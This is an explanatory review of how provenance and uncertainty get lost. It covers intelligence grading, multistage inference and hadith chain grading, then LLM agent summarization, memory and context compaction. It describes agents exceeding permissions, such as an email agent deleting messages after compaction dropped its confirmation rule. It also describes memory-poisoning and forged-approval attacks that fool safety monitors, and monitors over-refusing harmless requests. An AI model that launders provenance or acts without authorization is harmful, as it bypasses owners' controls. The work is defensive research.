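In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested how professional analysts read the code, with 25 analysts in one experiment and 27 in another. The analysts placed "cannot be judged" between the favorable and unfavorable labels, so they distinguished it from "bad". But when the letter was favorable and the number unfavorable, or the reverse, they agreed less with one another and rated the same combination less consistently when they saw it again. The code therefore worked worst for ratings such as A5 and E1, which are the main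 reason for having two scales.

### Whether the two ratings stay separate

The 37 captains in Samet's study were finishing an intelligence course and had the Army's definitions in front of them. In one task, they saw either the letter or the number of a rating and estimated the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten treated the letter and the number as unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, so that an A would usually come with a 1 and a B with a 2. At the end, 24 of the captains said they could not truly judge the two independently.

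Ratings in the field showed the same pattern. Samet cites an Army exercise in which the six matching pairs (A1, B2 and so on to F6) made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. A grade shared by about three quarters of rated reports is little help in choosing between them. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 appeals to raters because it protects them by sounding positive but not overconfident.

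Some correlation between the two ratings is reasonable because, as Samet points out, the source's record is the best estimate of a report's accuracy when an officer knows nothing else about it. But a later reader who counts the ratings as separate evidence will trust the report too much. Suppose a B means that a source is right 80% of the time, and the officer adds a 2 only because of the B. The report is then 80% likely to be accurate, but a reader who starts from even odds and counts each rating as 4 to 1 in favor gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

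The captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter. Samet showed them 100 pairs of conflicting reports, where one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. They believed the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. A drop of two letters changed their probability estimates about as much as a drop of one number. Giving the number more weight makes sense if it already reflects the source's reliability.

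The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. They ranked the 25 combinations of A to E and 1 to 5 in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs. But their probabilities for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and those for "not usually reliable" from about 0.15 to 0.70. A program that converted these letters into probabilities and multiplied them along a chain would rely on one person's reading of each word.

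Samet recommended replacing the two ratings with a single probability that the report is true, while keeping a separate record of each source's reliability for other uses. Of the captains, 21 favored a single scale and 16 did not. Numbers would remove much of the ambiguity, but using one number per report would again make an A5 look like an E3. Software can store both judgments as numbers, along with the evidence for each.

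On the number scale, a 1 means that other sources confirm the report, while the remaining grades describe how likely it is to be true. Samet asks how an officer should grade a highly improbable report that a few sources confirm. The modern definition of a 1 requires the sources to be independent, but the finished rating doesn't show whether anyone checked that they were.

### Treating a probable step as certain

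An analyst often has to decide whether a report is true before deciding what it implies. Psychologists call this multistage or cascaded inference.

Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is as likely as not. Armies move fuel to the border before 90% of attacks, but also do so 10% of the time when no attack is coming. Seeing the fuel would therefore raise the probability of an attack from 50% to 90%. But the analyst has only an informant, who reports fuel 80% of the time when it is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance of getting this report is

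- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if an attack is coming
- 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if it isn't

The report therefore raises the probability of an attack only to 74%. If the informant heard about the fuel from someone else, and each of them is right 80% of the time, the probability rises only to about 64%.

An analyst who concludes that the fuel is probably there, and then proceeds as if it were certainly there, will say 90% in both cases. In *The Best Guess Hypothesis in Multistage Inference* (1973), Gettys, Kelly and Peterson found evidence of this habit. People tended to treat the most likely intermediate conclusion as true and ignore the alternatives, which made their final probabilities too extreme.

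Courts face the same problem, because jurors must decide whether to believe a witness before they decide what the testimony proves. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin derive formulas for combining the parts of such evidence, and say that evidence law already recognizes many of the subtleties the formulas reveal. Johnson and Halpin developed Bayesian models of multistage inference for military intelligence, partly as a basis for software to help analysts.

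An AI agent would make the same mistake if it noted that a supplier had "probably" changed banks, dropped "probably" from a summary, and later treated the change as fact.

### Sources behind sources

The Admiralty code grades one source and one report. Suppose an informant graded B repeats what a cousin heard from a truck driver. The informant may have been graded B for reports of things they saw in person. The code has no rule for combining that grade with grades for the cousin and the driver, or for lowering it when nobody knows who the cousin and the driver are.

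A reliability grade earned on one subject is a poor guide to hearsay about another, as the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion illustrates. Lord Butler's review of that intelligence for the British government (2004) gave long reporting chains as one likely reason why so many reports had turned out to be unreliable or questionable. Sources who were reliable about some subjects had relied on sub-sources, and even sub-sub-sources, for others. One of the main British sources spoke with authority on some issues but on others was passing on what he had heard in his circle. The review also noted that officers had asked trusted agents about matters well outside their usual territory.

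The American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) examined the case of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed about a hundred reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed them without establishing whether he was reliable. The main American assessment of Iraq's weapons, in October 2002, relied almost entirely on him for its claims about the laboratories. The commission concluded that he had made up his account.

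A second source seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that this second source was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his earlier report. Analysts used the report in the October assessment, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in his speech to the United Nations the following February. With a derivation graph, analysts could have found every document that depended on the discredited report, provided that each document recorded its sources.

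The Silberman-Robb commission also found a problem close to circular reporting, in which analysts count one claim several times because it arrives by several routes. The president's daily briefings repeated the same material so often that a few sources looked like many. Under the Admiralty code, such repetition can raise a report's credibility rating from 2 to 1.

Chatbots can produce circular reporting too. In March 2023, The Verge reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had wrongly said that Google's chatbot, Bard, had been shut down. Bing cited a news article about a tweet that showed Bard saying it had been shut down, and Bard had cited a joke on the discussion site Hacker News. Bard, the article and Bing should not count as three independent sources, because they all trace back to the same joke.

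### Grading a chain of narrators

After Muhammad died in 632, sayings attributed to him, called hadiths, passed from one person to another, and Muslim scholars developed rules for these chains. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes the scholars' method and adapts it to AI systems.

A hadith comes with its isnād, the list of everyone who passed it on. Scholars kept biographical records of these narrators and graded both their integrity and their precision, much as one might check whether a tool can be manipulated and how often it makes accidental errors. A grade could rise or fall with new evidence. A narrator could also be graded reliable on law but not on history, or when reporting from one teacher but not another.

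Hadith critics graded a whole chain by its weakest narrator and downgraded any chain with a gap. Independent chains for the same report could raise its grade, but critics gave their agreement less weight if the chains met in one narrator, called the madār or pivot. They examined the content separately, since a sound chain could carry a defective text. Narrators who paraphrased a report often had to meet a stricter standard, because the result depended on their own understanding of it.

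The method depends on the chains being genuine. Raja notes that Western historians such as Joseph Schacht and G. H. A. Juynboll have questioned traditional ways of authenticating hadith. Schacht argued in 1950 that later scholars tended to extend chains back to earlier and more respected authorities. An AI system that reconstructs a chain after the fact similarly risks producing one that looks complete but is wrong.

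In Raja's version, the narrators are sources, scrapers, language models and human contributors. The system grades each one separately for every subject and gives a model a new, blank record when its version changes. It then combines the grade of the chain with a check of the claim against what it already stores:

| Chain | Content is consistent | Content is contradicted | Content can't be checked |
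|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all narrators reliable | Use | Human review | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, a narrator ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Human review | Human review |
| A weak narrator or a gap | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Human review |
| A rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Like the Admiralty code, the table treats the source and the content separately, but it also covers chains with several steps and assigns an action to each result. If the supplier's web page is ungraded and every later step is reliable, a new account number that contradicts the company's records goes to a person. That seems right, because the notice might be a forgery or a real change.

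The second row is riskier. An ungraded narrator ranks above one known to be weak, so a rejected source could come back under a new name and get better treatment than before. The system would use its claims, with a caveat, if nothing in the company's records contradicted them.

Raja also adjusts the weakest-link rule for language models. A step that can only lose information, such as extraction, cannot raise a chain's grade. A model that writes new text can raise it, because the model might repair an earlier error. The grade can rise only as far as the model's own grade, and only if another chain supports the repair. Raja's software records when a text passes through the same poor summarizer twice, but doesn't yet lower the grade for it.

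### Raja's test on textbook claims

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims that a language model had extracted from two sets of physics textbooks. Raja randomly assigned each claim to one of two scrapers and one of two "ingestion" models, which turn extracted text into stored articles, then deliberately damaged some of the claims, for example by swapping digits or dropping a "not". The system audited 30% of the claims to learn the narrators' grades, and Raja evaluated it on the other 14,001.

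| Narrator | Intended fault rate | Grade the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable |
| Better ingestion model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse ingestion model | 15% | Rejected |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chain included a rejected narrator, or 29% of the evaluation set. This confirms that the software follows its rule, not that the rule is good. The rejected narrator was the worse ingestion model, which left 85% of claims intact. About 70% to 84% of the quarantined claims were therefore undamaged, depending on which scraper had also handled them. For bank details, it may be worth discarding several good claims to stop one bad one, but a general knowledge base would lose a lot of sound material.

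The system learned three of the four grades correctly but gave no grade to the least reliable narrator, the older scraper. Raja explains that this scraper appeared too rarely in the audited claims to be graded in any subject. That is hard to reconcile with the design, which should have sent about half of all claims through it, and with Raja's remark that it was among the largest sources of faults. An ungraded narrator doesn't trigger quarantine, so the system did not reject claims just because they had passed through the worst scraper.

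The grades also depended on how much bad evidence the system required before lowering a grade. In a separate test of five settings, the system learned at most two of the four grades correctly. With the most lenient settings, it learned none correctly, though those settings let it use more claims.

The system released at most 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison and 7.1% to 10.0% in the test of different settings. None of the released claims was damaged, but the grades may not be the only reason, because the experiment also included a simulated human reviewer who never made a mistake. Raja had planned to compare error rates with a system that relied on a model's confidence, with both releasing the same share of claims. The lowest share in that comparison was 20%, which Raja's system couldn't reach. The confidence-based system would have been a weak competitor anyway, because its scores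 were artificial and had almost no relation to the damage.

The content check was the bottleneck. It compares words and searches for negations, and its results were inconclusive for most ordinary prose. Under the table's second row, a claim that can't be checked goes to human review if any narrator in its chain is ungraded or middling, and the reviewers had time for only a fraction of these claims.

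A better content check would still need human judgment. In an earlier trial, a language model found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks, and Raja confirmed all of them. In every pair, both statements were correct in their own context, such as the formulas for the momentum of a slow-moving object and of a photon. A system that discarded one statement from each pair would have deleted 19 correct statements.

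Raja tested corroboration separately, because the two sets of textbooks rarely made the same claim. In one experiment, the system compared sentences from the English Wikipedia with sentences from the Simple English Wikipedia. It raised the grade of a weak chain in all 603 pairs it evaluated. It also correctly did not raise the grade in eight control cases, including one in which both chains used models from the same family. But as Raja points out, editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the ordinary English ones. Some pairs may therefore have been circular reporting, with the same claim worded in two ways.

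In a second experiment, with textbooks by different authors and publishers, the system raised the grade in all 104 pairs, but Raja ran no control cases. The independence check looks for shared narrators, model families and upstream sources, but two textbooks that had each inherited the same long-standing mistake would still pass it.

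## How summarization removes provenance

Hadith critics could grade a chain of transmission because each report named its narrators. An agent's notes often don't list their sources, and a summarizer can remove the last trace of a source by shortening one sentence.

Suppose the summarizer in the supplier example receives the text "According to an unconfirmed notice on a web page, the supplier's account may have changed" and writes "The supplier's account changed." The new account number still matches the source exactly, but the agent has lost most of what it needs to judge the claim. A summary can drop five kinds of information about a claim's origin.

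| What the summary loses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The source's name | According to a web page, the account changed | The account changed |
| The fact that nobody checked | New account number (unconfirmed) | New account number |
| A hedge | The supplier may have changed banks | The supplier changed banks |
| The speaker's role | A web page asks customers to use the new account | The user wants to use the new account |
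| The link between a caveat and its claim | The invoice is confirmed, but the account number is not | The invoice and account number have arrived. Confirmation is incomplete |

These are all forms of provenance laundering, a transformation that makes information look more trustworthy than its origin justifies, whether or not an attacker is involved.

If the agent's memory holds only the short sentence and a record that the summarizer wrote it, all four rules score the summarizer, which has a fidelity of 0.90, instead of the web page.

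- The minimum rule gives 0.90 instead of 0.60. If it uses labels, the note is trusted, because the company trusts its own summarizer.
- The product rule gives 0.90 instead of 0.50, because the page, the scraper and the extraction tool have dropped out of the calculation.
- The weighted rule puts all the weight on the summarizer's text, the only input on record, and also gives 0.90.
- The learned rule uses the summarizer's past results. If its notes about delivery dates and invoice totals were nearly always right, a forged account number gets the same high score.

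Summarization can also create false corroboration. If two summarizers condense the same page, their notes look like independent reports, and the independence formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, when the correct figure is still 0.594.

The company might not notice any of this when it measures hop fidelity, because a test that checks whether summaries contain the right account number would count this one as a success. Systems such as FIDES carry labels outside the text, so they don't depend on the summary's wording, but an agent that has only the text can't reconstruct what the summary left out.

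### Removing the word "unverified"

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how much a single mark on a claim can change a model's decision. Eleven language models acted as safety monitors, which approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorization, such as approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. In one version, each action came with a note, marked "UNVERIFIED", that a planning agent asserts it is authorized. In another, the note stated only that the action is authorized. A third version left out the claim, and a fourth marked it as verified.

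The table shows how often each monitor approved the risky actions. For the open-weight models, the figure is the average probability the model assigned to approving. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, it is the share of repeated tries in which the model approved.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
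| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
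| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Approval rose from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Without the mark, most monitors treated the claim almost as if someone had verified it. The monitors tested are mostly small models from 2024, and none is a frontier model, so the effects may differ in size in the strongest current systems.

Marking claims as unverified protected only some of the monitors. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorization and 99% when someone made a claim marked as unverified. The mark also made some monitors too cautious. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for 16 harmless requests fell from 70% to 40% when their notes included the mark.

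Removing the mark in this test also removed "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the claim lost both its source's name and its status. Further tests suggest that the status matters more. When the note called the claim only "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% when the note used the word "UNVERIFIED". On two existing sets of harmful requests and unsafe tool calls, Hu kept "A supervisor reports" and dropped only the mark. Average approval across nine models rose from 22.5% to 29.8% on the first set and from 62.9% to 73.5% on the second. These increases are much smaller than the largest in the table, perhaps because authorization matters less when a request is plainly harmful.

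Hu then examined whether ordinary summarizing removes the status. Five small models each wrote 12 summaries, and two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded them. The status was missing from 10% to 13% of the summaries, depending on the grader, and missing or weakened in 17%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accounted for nearly all the outright losses. The other four together lost the status in only one of 48 summaries.

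Memory notes lost the status much more often. When five models each shortened 50 messages for storage, the best model dropped the status from 36% of its notes and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped it from 90%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B had kept the status in all 12 of its summaries. The task instructions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model, and a company can't assume a model that summarizes faithfully will also write faithful notes.

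### Why a better summarizer didn't help much

Hu also ran the steps in sequence. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized each marked note, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a separate monitor made the decision.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, original note | Risky actions approved, after both steps | Safe actions refused, original note | Safe actions refused, after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
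| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The monitors treated nearly every request as suspicious while the mark was there. The two steps removed it, so the monitors approved the safe requests and most of the risky ones.

A better summarizer only partly solved the problem in Hu's test. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, wording about verification survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%. The two monitors still approved 48% and 43% of the risky actions, down from 58% and 53%. With the original note, they approved at most 4%.

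The better summaries often kept the caveat but moved it to a separate sentence at the end, after presenting the authorization as the main statement, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The second sentence doesn't make clear what is unverified. In a small follow-up, Hu put the same warning back into damaged notes, either at the end or right beside the claim. With Qwen2.5-7B as monitor, approval was 99% with the warning at the end and 57% with it beside the claim. The gap was 20 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B and 5 for Llama-3.1-8B, but each monitor saw only four such notes.

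Numbers can lose their context in the same way. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that when agents pass on structured data, an uncertainty value may be kept without the link to what it qualifies. A supplier record that ends with "confidence 0.6" is of little use if the 0.6 could refer to the account number, the invoice or the supplier's address.

### Whose statement it was

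Each message in an agent's context normally has a role label, such as user, assistant or tool. OpenAI's rules about authority rely on these labels, but a memory note often omits them.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations to test this. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something, such as which city they live in. In the other, the same statement comes from a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They tested seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the statements from a tool or the assistant became memories that looked as if the user had made or approved them. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of those statements.

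On average, the models left out 74.0% of the outside statements, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% with more authority than their sources allowed. So about two thirds of the outside statements they stored gained false authority. These models were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, and the stronger ones were not consistently safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave false authority to 30.4% of the statements. GPT-5.5 did so with only 5.2%, but mostly because it stored few of them.

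The next test measured what agents do with such memories. Given a note with no source, the same seven models took the requested action 50.3% of the time when the original source didn't permit it and 49.4% of the time when it did. The notes were worded identically, so the models couldn't distinguish the two cases. Naming the source in the note lowered the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. An agent might well have paid, then, even if the supplier note had kept the words "according to a web page".

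Roles can also disappear before a model writes anything. When a long conversation fills the context, many agents replace it with a summary and continue from that, a step called context compaction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the compaction code of nine open-source coding agents. Five first flatten the conversation into one block of plain text, so the record of who said what becomes part of the text. The other four keep each speaker's role as separate data, which the content of a message can't alter.

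Dabirsiaghi gave all nine agents the same outside text, written to pass as the user's approval. Each agent had 15 runs, spread over three frontier models. The five agents that flattened the conversation recorded the text as real approval in 87% to 100% of runs, and the other four never did. In a separate test of one of the flattening agents, models from three companies made the error 67% to 69% of the time. A stronger model is unlikely to fix this, because flattening removes the roles before the summarizer receives the conversation.

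The four safer agents often kept the outside text in their summaries too, but described it as something they had read in a document. This distinction matters when agents later act on their summaries. In another test, agents whose summaries falsely attributed a restriction to the user followed it 92% of the time, compared with 98% for a restriction the user had actually given.

### Permissions that nobody gave

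*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies the same kind of error without an attacker. Its benchmark, EAL-Bench, consists of invented company histories in which permissions change. One model turns each history into a memory, and a second model uses only that memory to decide whether to carry out a purchase, system change or trade. A program keeps the correct list of permissions, which neither model can see.

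In one example, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry doesn't authorize anything, but one model adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone requests $6,000 of refreshments, a second model places the order.

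Seven models wrote memories as free text or structured records. They wrote each memory either in one pass from the full history or in stages, each time using the previous memory and the newest messages.

| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in stages | 14.9% | 90.2% |
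| Structured records, written once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in stages | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Updating in stages caused most of the errors. The full history shows that the purchasing entry changed nothing, but a model updating in stages gets only its old notes and the new entry, so it has to guess. Structured records made the errors easier to find, but those updated in stages contained more false permissions than free text seemed to. At worst, they showed 45.4% of the unauthorized requests as permitted.

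Once a false permission was in memory, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the second model took the same action in 1 of 390 trials. The second model was following the evidence it had, so making it more careful would do little good.

The false permissions had two main causes. In the purchasing and finance histories, the models mostly misread someone's passing remark as a change of permission. The share of unauthorized requests that looked permitted rose from 0.5% with no such remarks about an outdated permission to 17.5% with two. In the cybersecurity histories, the more common cause was that the software rejected a badly formed update, which left a cancelled permission in force. Agents could also produce misleading remarks themselves. After Cerruti and colleagues added logs of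 the agents' decisions to the histories, the models created 171 permission records with no other support, compared with 4 in a control group. These extra records raised unauthorized actions by less than three percentage points, but authorized actions fell 14.3 points below the control.

All seven memory writers made such errors in every domain. They included recent models such as Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.2, but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The histories are synthetic, and Cerruti and colleagues wrote them to contain misleading remarks, so the error rates don't show how often real agents invent permissions.

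### Hedges

Words such as "may", "reportedly" and "I think" show how sure a speaker is, and they are easy to cut because a sentence is still grammatical without them. There is less evidence on how often summarizers cut them than on lost permissions.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges, and any increase in formal hedges was too small to offset the loss. A summarizer may therefore be more likely to drop the "I think" from an employee's "I think they've moved to another bank" than to drop "subject to confirmation" from a contract.

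Even human-written summaries can be more confident than the text they condense. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a single language model to judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. An agent that retrieves only abstracts would pick up this extra confidence before summarizing anything. Language models may also be changing how people write abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after such models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This figure doesn't measure how summarizers behave, and the drop may have other causes.

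Frontier models make related mistakes when they summarize an agent's work. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each, and replaced its context with a summary a tenth as long. The agent then finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across twelve recent models used as summarizers, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. Some failures happened because the summary left out information, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. In others, the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent stopped too soon.

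Sometimes a summarizer receives no hedge to preserve. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out that a tool call or a data field records only the option a model chose. A model that rated one account number only slightly more likely than another produces the same output as a model that rated it certain. If the extraction tool in the supplier example gave similar probabilities to two numbers on the page, even a perfect summarizer would receive only one number, with no sign of the uncertainty.

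### Summaries of summaries

In Cao and Dou's experiment, the share of claims that kept their meaning fell unevenly with repeated summarizing. Summarizing also tends to remove restrictions on what an agent may do. Cerruti and colleagues recount that in February 2026, an email agent compacted its context and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had asked it only to review.

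*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. In larger tests, mostly with small or open-weight models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation.

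Whether an agent follows a rule can depend more on the summarizer than on the model that acts. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven mostly mid-sized models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full conversation was in its context. After the conversation was replaced with a summary once, they broke the rule 30% of the time overall, 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and 0% when it had kept it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries but 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. A company that tests only the acting agent would miss failures caused by the summarizer.

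Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed stronger models through many compactions. The agents had to recreate existing software under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarization instructions asked for constraints. Each summary was based on the one before, so later summaries could not recover a lost rule. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. Part of the increase may reflect which models compacted most often, since the later summaries come only from the longest runs.

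Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The first summary after an instruction dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the restrictions, though not correctly.

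False approvals seem to last longer than real restrictions, perhaps because approvals help an agent get on with its task and restrictions hold it back. Dabirsiaghi ran five compactions in a row and found that a false claim in the first summary was still in the fifth. If this pattern is general, repeated summarizing gradually makes an agent more permissive, in addition to introducing random errors. However, no study has tested false approvals and real restrictions side by side.

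An agent can recover some lost information by looking it up again. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, coding tasks succeeded more often when compaction came late (86.1%) than when it came early (64.0%), probably because much of the work had been saved in files by then. Web searches succeeded less often with late compaction (34.6%) than with early compaction (52.9%), since the evidence existed only in the conversation. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions if a system discards the originals, because each mistake also affects what the agent retrieves for the next summary. It predicts a roughly flat error rate if the system keeps them.

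Discarding the originals also makes later corrections harder. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) notes that summarizers tend to keep a conclusion and drop the working behind it, and nobody can recalculate a result without its inputs. If the company learns in June that the web page with the new account number was forged, it will want to find every note that relied on the page. A search for the page's address won't find a note that reads only "The supplier's account changed."

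## Recording origin outside the text, and raising trust again

Several research groups proposed nearly the same fix in 2026. The software that runs the agent, often called the platform, records where data came from when it arrives. It keeps that record in fields the model can't write to, and attaches it to whatever the model later makes from the data. Summarizing or rewording the data then can't raise its trust label. Raising the label requires endorsement, a deliberate, recorded decision to trust the data more.

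In the supplier example, the platform would mark the notice "external" on arrival. The summarizer might still drop the caveat, but its sentence would carry the mark, so the omission wouldn't give the agent permission to pay.

### A firewall for memory

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, present the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which sits between an agent's memory and its tools. It stores each note with its source, its trust level, a history of how the text has changed, and labels for risk and outside origin. There are six trust levels, from lowest to highest:

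1. unknown
2. external, such as a web page or an email
3. trusted tool
4. user history
5. confirmed by the user
6. system

The firewall applies the minimum rule to each claim instead of to the whole note, so a claim gets no more authority than the least authoritative source that supports it. If a note combines an invoice total from the company's accounting tool with an account number from a web page, the total keeps the "trusted tool" level and only the account number drops to "external". This should reduce label creep. When a trusted tool reads outside data, its output gets that data's lower level.

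Before each tool call, the firewall identifies which notes supplied the details of the action. It uses the notes' identifiers if the call lists them, and otherwise looks for notes that record the same account, file or address. If several notes match, or one matches only in part, it keeps all the candidates and uses the lowest trust level among them. This prevents a confirmed note about one supplier from raising the trust given to another supplier's account number. The firewall then compares the resulting trust level with the risk of the action.

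| Action | Lowest trust level allowed |
|---|---|
| Search for or read something | External |
| Open a saved workflow or go to an account | User history |
| Send an email, publish a post or delete a file | Confirmed by the user |
| Pay or book | Confirmed by the user |
| Change a password | Confirmed by the user |

The agent may use the supplier's notice to look things up, but not to make a payment. Once someone at the company confirms the account, the platform records who confirmed it, which account they confirmed and what kind of action the confirmation covers, and the payment can go through. A web page that contains the words "user-confirmed" gains no trust from them, because the firewall checks the recorded fields and not the text.

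Xu and colleagues compared the firewall with a filter that searches notes for suspicious content, and with the same risk check applied to notes with no recorded origin. The table shows how often an attack caused a high-risk action that the user hadn't authorized. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the memories for the first three tests, and Mistral-7B wrote those for the last.

| Test | No defense | Content filter | Risk check without origin | Firewall |
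|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 synthetic attacks | 93% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 attacks with more indirect wording | 93% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 96 attacks based on AgentDojo | 49% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 attacks on test websites | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The risk check without origin information stopped the attacks only because it could never find a confirmation, so it also blocked every action that users really had confirmed. The firewall allowed all of those confirmed actions. Writing the source into the note's text, without a check before the action, did not stop the synthetic attacks, which succeeded 97% and 100% of the time with two smaller models as memory writers.

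The zeros in the last column follow almost directly from the design. Every attack came from a source marked external, every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation, and the firewall bases its decisions on those records. The tests show that rewording an attack doesn't get around the rule, but they provide little evidence of how accurately a real platform would record sources and confirmations.

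Xu and colleagues therefore deliberately damaged the fields in 726 cases taken from recorded AgentDojo runs. When they deleted the source from 20% of the records, no attack succeeded, but the firewall let through only 81% of the confirmed actions. The firewall treats a missing source as "unknown", the lowest trust level, whereas *MAP-Graph* can raise a note's trust level after the link to its source is lost. False entries did more harm than missing ones. When 10% of the records had forged confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of risky actions were relabeled as harmless, 11.2% succeeded. In both cases, the attack success rate was close to the error rate.

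### Three results about laundering

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, asks which kinds of rule can withstand an attacker who tries to launder the origin of a stored note. The attacker has three methods:

- **Self-summarization.** The agent rewrites a web page as its own note, and the link to the page disappears.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A trusted tool returns text that the attacker supplied, such as an account number that the agent copied from the page and typed into the company's payment system.
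- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several items that agree with one another.

Louck proved three results about them. In plain words, they are:

1. An attacker can defeat a rule that judges a note by its text, or by a derivation record that rewording can break. The sequence that does it is short: store an untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. If the software doesn't fix a note's origin when it writes the note, an unauthorized action is possible.
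3. If the software does fix the origin, and only a controlled form of endorsement can raise the note's authority, no unauthorized action is possible.

A program checked these results in a small model of an agent, with three places in memory, at most two sessions and a requirement of two endorsers. For the third result, it examined all 3,270 states that the model can reach. Another check confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, and Louck gives a handwritten argument that the same holds for any number of notes and sessions. There is not yet a computer-checked proof for agents of every size.

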